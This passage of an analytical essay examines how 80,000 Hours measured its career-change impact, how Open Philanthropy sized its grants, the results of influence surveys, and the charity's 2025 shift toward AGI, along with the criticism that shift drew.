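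Cotra's factor of two and Beckstead's "at least half" measure different things. Beckstead gave a minimum for the share of all IASPCs that were meaningful, while Cotra estimated how far the charity had exaggerated its part in changes that had mostly happened. If her discount also applied to the 2017 estimate, the ratio of 9.6 would become 4.8, or 3.1 without the $20 million person.

It would do more damage to a cautious estimate in the 2018 review. There, 80,000 Hours valued a typical change rated 100 at a year or more of extra work, about as useful as its own staff's, and put the cost at 0.45 years of staff time. Halving the benefit leaves it only slightly above the cost. (The same review cites donors and researchers who valued such a change at $1 million to $3 million, compared with about $45,000 in spending, though the charity's own totals imply nearer $53,000. It warned that there were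 significant reasons to think these valuations too high.)

80,000 Hours listed other errors that mostly favoured it. When it claimed to have sped up someone's progress, it hadn't properly counted the skills and contacts the person would have gained in the meantime. Its estimates of opportunity cost were "conceptually confused" in a way that probably made it look more cost-effective. It also accepted some of the criticism of its tone. The 2018 review reports that some outside advisers found its promotion "salesy", although they generally couldn't point to particular pieces.

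Cotra could check these cases, but most readers can't, because the 2017 table of the top ten lists values, ranges and dates but no names, jobs or fields. No outsider can therefore assess the person who accounts for 36% of the total.

80,000 Hours also showed its reviews to large donors before the public. It published its 2018 review only after some of its largest donors had replied, and did the same with the next review (80,000 Hours, 2020). It removed confidential information from the 2020 review before publishing it.

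### Fewer points, then new measures

Even before Cotra's findings, the charity's points total had fallen from 2,211 in 2017 to 1,713 in 2018, short of its 2018 target of 2,200. The 2017 total is a restated figure and is now clearly below Open Philanthropy's higher forecast of 2,400.

The total did not grow, mainly because no new change was rated 1,000 in 2018. Excluding the one change rated 1,000 in 2017, the total would have grown by about 30%, because the number of changes rated 100 rose from two to ten. Most of those ten came from work in earlier years, so they are weak evidence of how well 80,000 Hours did in 2018.

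Changes rated 10 fell from 50 to 38. 80,000 Hours thought its staff had become stricter in their ratings and had understated the number by about 20%. It had also been short of one adviser for more than six months, and it couldn't rule out that advising had become less effective. Changes rated 1 fell from 632 to 487, mainly because 80,000 Hours had put less effort into finding them. The number of people who filled in an impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909 after it removed several prominent survey requests from its website.

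That year it also began to record cases where it had made things worse, and had found five by the end of 2018. It later learned of another kind of harm. An adviser had been too relaxed about the risks of some biological research, and the person being advised published work and later regretted it, because it might help others develop dangerous technologies.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours decided to replace the IASPC. It found that staff had rated changes inconsistently, that many donors had no use for the measure, and that it often didn't help the charity set its own priorities. Two measures took its place:

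- **Discounted, impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs)** express the value of the top plan changes, which staff investigate in depth. As the name suggests, the unit is a year of work at the peak of someone's career, adjusted for how much good the work does and discounted if it comes later.
- **Criteria-based plan changes** cover more people and are quicker to assess. In the version 80,000 Hours used in 2022, a person counts if they have taken a different job or graduate course and say there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without the charity.

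The criteria-based measure fixes one weakness of the old definition by no longer counting people who only intend to make a move. But it can still include someone who had a 70% chance of making the same move anyway.

DIPYs take staff hundreds of hours to produce and appear years late, and raters often disagree about them. The case studies behind them are still confidential. They also depend heavily on how valuable one thinks a field is, so a reader who doubts that AI safety research helps could value many of the top changes at zero.

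Under the new measures, Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported 11 net new top plan changes and 188 criteria-based ones for 2020. He also cut his estimate of plan changes per staff member in 2018 and 2019 by 20%, and said neither year had matched 2017 despite a larger budget. His best explanation was that the charity's audience had grown very fast between 2015 and 2017, which gave it a one-off supply of people who were easy to help.

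Todd expected plan changes per staff member to hold steady or decline moderately, and thought expansion would be well worthwhile at that rate. 80,000 Hours later guessed that it was still seeing diminishing returns per staff member.

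## The grants after 2017 and the move towards AI safety

Open Philanthropy was giving 80,000 Hours far more money while the charity was revising its estimates downwards. By November 2025, Open Philanthropy had listed 13 grants to the charity, worth $39.4 million. Four of them, totalling $10.6 million, were for marketing, and the rest were for general support.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
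| 2017 | General support | $1,125,000 |
| February 2018 | General support | $510,000 |
| February 2019 | General support | $4,795,803 |
| February 2020 | General support | $3,457,284 |
| May 2022 | General support | $1,250,000 |
| June 2022 | Marketing | $3,000,000 |
| Early 2023 | General support | $1,200,000 |
| April 2023 | Marketing | $2,492,000 |
| May 2023 | General support | $5,575,238 |
| October 2023 | General support (two grants) | $4,250,000 |
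| October 2023 | Marketing | $2,400,000 |
| October 2024 | General support | $6,600,000 |
| February 2025 | Marketing | $2,700,000 |

Open Philanthropy granted about three-quarters of the money in May 2022 or later. The two-year gap before that probably doesn't reflect doubt about 80,000 Hours, because in November 2020 Todd wanted only $1.73 million in commitments to last until December 2022, and expected to get it from donors he was already in touch with.

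From 2022 to 2024 the grants totalled $26.8 million, slightly more than the $26.1 million that 80,000 Hours spent in those years. Other donors also gave, and some of the grant money was probably for later years, so Open Philanthropy didn't pay for all of that spending. But the charity could hardly have grown as it did without the grants.

There may have been further grants since. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists the total from all donors as about £30.9 million in May 2024, and 80,000 Hours put it at about £45 million in January 2026. The two grants in the table from that period total roughly £7 million, about half the increase. The rest could be gifts from other donors, instalments of earlier grants, or new grants from Coefficient Giving.

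The 2020 grant also has two published figures. Open Philanthropy lists $3,457,284, but Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* lists $2,893,125, and neither explains the difference of about $564,000. My best guess is that the grant was later increased and Good Ventures never updated its page, since that page also has an older description of the funding programme. The higher figure was in use by mid-2022, when the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry put Open Philanthropy's total at over $9.8 million. The first four grants reach that total only with that figure.

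### How Open Philanthropy set the amounts

Open Philanthropy used the formula it had announced in 2017 to set the 2018 grant at $510,000, based on other donors' gifts. On the page for the renewal, it quoted the formula and added no new assessment. What 80,000 Hours achieved in 2017 could raise the amount only if it persuaded other donors to give more.

The formula relied on other donors' judgement, which was useful only if those donors had investigated the charity themselves. Open Philanthropy later had reason to doubt that they had.

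Open Philanthropy dropped the formula after a year. According to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)*, the next grant was $4.8 million over two years, so each year's share was nearly five times the 2018 grant. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy was trying out a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers, instead of a single programme officer, to set grant sizes for several of its largest grantees in effective altruism.

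Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the procedure. Members read material from the organisations and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could use well. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving part of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. If three members wanted to give a charity $2 million, $3 million and $7 million, it would get $4 million, even though two of them thought that was too much. Open Philanthropy preferred averaging to majority or consensus decisions because it left room for individual judgement. Averaging also means one enthusiast can raise a grant a lot, while a sceptic has limited influence because nobody can vote for less than zero.

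Open Philanthropy said it wanted a committee because it had struggled to judge the right size for these grants, and to understand each organisation well enough to hold it to account, given how much of the organisation's funding came from Open Philanthropy. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations had been.

Open Philanthropy named the committee as the investigator of the February 2020 grant. It wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups, but that the committee's aggregated judgements had set the amount. Only the 2017 page discusses pros and cons in any detail, so the old complaints about salesmanship, networking and shared credit presumably still stood. The 2020 page doesn't mention Cotra's finding that 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact by a factor of two, and readers can't tell whether the finding affected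 anyone's vote.

Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022, and two of its teams took over the work, one for global catastrophic risks and one for effective altruism in global health and wellbeing. The later grant pages contain almost no assessment. For the largest grant, $6.6 million in October 2024, Open Philanthropy published three sentences, which give the amount, describe the charity, and name the previous grant and the funding category. The pages for marketing grants are just as brief, and none of them repeats the 2017 condition that the second year's marketing money depended on good results in the first.

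### Surveys of the charity's influence

Open Philanthropy collected its own evidence between the 2020 and 2022 grants. In autumn 2020 it surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future. In practice, this mostly meant reducing the risks of advanced AI and pandemics, or building the EA community. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, wrote that the goal was to make better-informed grants.

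Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offering them $200 each, and 217 responded, a very high rate for a questionnaire that took around three hours. Its advisers considered most of them likely to have especially valuable careers. Staff and advisers, including members of the committee, then gave each respondent a confidential weight for the expected value of their career, so helping one person with a high weight could count for more than helping several others.

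The survey measured influence in two ways. Respondents first listed anything in their lives that had increased their expected positive impact, and picked the four most important factors. Later they rated 34 named organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same amounts for harm.

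80,000 Hours was in a small top group by both methods, along with the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and student EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. No single influence got more than 10% of the points. EA groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours when respondents wrote their own answers, but came fourth or seventh when respondents worked from the list. Rose was more suspicious of the answers from the list, since people may credit an organisation simply because they like it. But when someone wrote that 80,000 Hours' coaching had helped, half the credit went to the individual coach, which lowered the charity's score.

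The results are also relevant to Open Philanthropy's earlier worry about networking. Among the factors that staff could categorise, direct contact with particular people received about 30% of the credit, compared with about 40% for all organisations combined.

This survey is stronger evidence than the charity's own counts, because the funder chose most of the respondents and asked about other influences at the same time. It was not fully independent, because some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked at organisations on the list, and leaders of several organisations, including 80,000 Hours, gave feedback on the design. The respondents were also mostly success stories, so Open Philanthropy could learn little from it about people whom the charity had put off. Rose thought that most of the effects it recorded had happened between 2015 and 2018, before most of the growth that the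 later grants paid for. The scores also did not adjust for cost, so even the charity with the highest score could be a poor use of additional funding.

The EA Survey, which is open to anyone in the community, reaches many more people. In 2024, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in effective altruism, the highest share for any answer. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% named it, second only to personal connections. Respondents could choose several answers, and nearly a fifth had come to the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the 59% to 53%, which is still the highest figure. However, this question measures how people got involved in the community, which they can do without changing career.

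*EA Survey 2020* also reports that 9.6% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as a negative influence on their involvement, again second to personal contacts. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the survey, thought the likely reason was that so many respondents had come across the charity. In 80,000 Hours' own 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents considered the charity the most influential EA resource for their careers, but this is much weaker evidence of its relative importance because the respondents were its own users.

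### From effective altruism to AI

Open Philanthropy described its first two grants to 80,000 Hours, in 2017 and 2018, as support for effective altruism (EA). Its database now lists all 13 grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". It also seems to have changed the wording of some older pages. For the June 2022 marketing grant, Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)* refers to a community focused on reducing global catastrophic risks, while Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing* has nearly the same text but refers to the EA community. Good Ventures used the EA wording again for the April 2023 grant, but its *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* uses the catastrophic risks wording.

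The label on an old grant is therefore poor evidence of why Open Philanthropy made the grant. The new label doesn't show that AI was the reason either, since the category also covers pandemics. Neither the 2017 page nor the page for the $6.6 million grant seven years later mentions AI. Beckstead's 2017 talk, in which he put recruiting people for AI and other catastrophic risks first, is better evidence of what the funder wanted.

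80,000 Hours has been much more explicit, writing in its 2025 strategy announcement that it had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. That was before Open Philanthropy's first grant, so the funder's money can't have prompted that ranking, though it may well have helped the charity act on it. The career changes took longer to follow. Only four of the 32 changes that 80,000 Hours rated 10 in 2015 and 2016 were related to AI. By 2017 the charity's largest focus was technical AI safety, research on making AI systems behave as intended.

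In early 2025, 80,000 Hours made artificial general intelligence (AGI) its primary focus. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. 80,000 Hours thought that companies could plausibly build it by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people had limited time to influence AGI, before laws and norms were settled, and that it could help more people do so.

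The change affected some programmes more than others. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, but the podcast had covered many subjects. The website would keep its old articles but publish very little new material that wasn't relevant to AI. The job board would still list jobs outside AI, but it would set a higher bar for them and rely more on outside evaluators for global health, climate change and animal welfare. Staff were to ask how much a piece of work helped AI go better, so they could still cover topics such as the use of AI to make biological weapons.

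### Objections to the narrower focus

In a comment on the announcement, a reader named Rocky argued that 80,000 Hours was giving up a careers service that covered many causes and that others couldn't easily rebuild, because it had 13 years of refinement, a well-known name and a high place in search results. Rocky thought smaller groups couldn't fill the gap soon, and would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, with at least a lean version of the old service kept under the old name. Rocky added that even if AGI arrives within five years, the world needs specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they are convinced about AI.

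A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still build one. But the charity also had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, and the site didn't convey how urgent staff thought AI was. The staff member accepted that work on nuclear and biological risks mattered, and that a narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience and so even reduce the charity's impact on AI. But staff saw a greater risk in missing new audiences and failing to tell people what they really believed.

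I find it hard to say who is right about the audience, because neither side had figures for how many people arrive with general career questions and end up working on AI. The argument for a separate organisation is stronger if that number is large.

Another critic thought 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the analysis of causes finished, when comparing causes had always been its basic purpose. Arden Koehler, who was its head of web in 2020, answered that organisations always have to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but an intermediate goal needs checking from time to time, and 80,000 Hours now plans to do little or no research on careers outside AI. A commenter called untanglerfish proposed a public commitment to return to the broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a set amount or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. In its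 announcement, 80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing but would need fairly strong reasons to change course, and it had named no thresholds.

### Growth, advertising and placements

The larger grants paid for a much larger organisation. 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that three of its four programmes had two to three times as much engagement in 2022 as in 2020, while its costs roughly doubled to $6.7 million. The organisation looks less efficient over the next two years, when costs rose by 56% and staff numbers by 53%, but the time people spent with its content rose by only 30% and advising calls fell from 1,423 to 1,317. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' forum post about its latest review calculated that it spent about $15 per hour of engagement in 2022 and $18 in 2024.

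That calculation is a bit unfair to the charity, because the hours leave out advising and the job board, where clicks on vacancies more than doubled. Engagement then more than doubled in 2025, mostly because of video. One film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had 5.1 million views. Views are easier to get than career changes, however, and 80,000 Hours suspected that its podcast audience on YouTube might be less engaged than its listeners elsewhere.

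80,000 Hours warned that its review of 2023 to mid-2025 was more positive than a fuller one would have been, so its bad news deserves some weight. The charity spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships in that period. Results on average met or exceeded its expectations, and newsletter subscribers doubled between 2022 and 2024, to about 563,000. But an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the adverts weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as the charity wanted. 80,000 Hours decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, keep giving away books, and put more into videos and other content that people find without adverts.

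80,000 Hours had seen something similar in 2017, when $11,000 of Facebook adverts attracted many subscribers but produced little evidence of changed careers. This time it spent more than 400 times as much. It didn't publish the cost of attracting a promising user, so outsiders can't judge how far the adverts fell short. The timing was awkward for the funder, which had made its $2.7 million marketing grant that February. At the new rate of spending, that grant would cover more than two and a half years of marketing.

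For some programmes, 80,000 Hours also counts people who started new roles, which is closer to what a funder wants to know. It knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity, such as a grant or volunteer project, through its job board in 2024. It thought the true number might be up to three times as high, because some people report late and many never report at all. Some of the people who found opportunities through the board would surely have found the same ones elsewhere.

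80,000 Hours counts results more strictly for its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of possible candidates. It paused the service in January 2021, when early data suggested it was less cost-effective than advising, and restarted it in 2023. After the restart, the service carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference to who was hired. That is about one placement for every 20 searches, but more than half of the searches seem to date from 2025, so many employers may not have finished hiring.

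A low success rate may also be acceptable when each search takes little staff time. A search used to take two to five hours, and automation has cut this to as little as five minutes. Even at the old rate, 24 placements would have taken about 40 to 100 hours each, not counting the work of building the service. The count of placements doesn't subtract what the recruits would have achieved in other jobs, which could be a lot if they were already working on the same problems.
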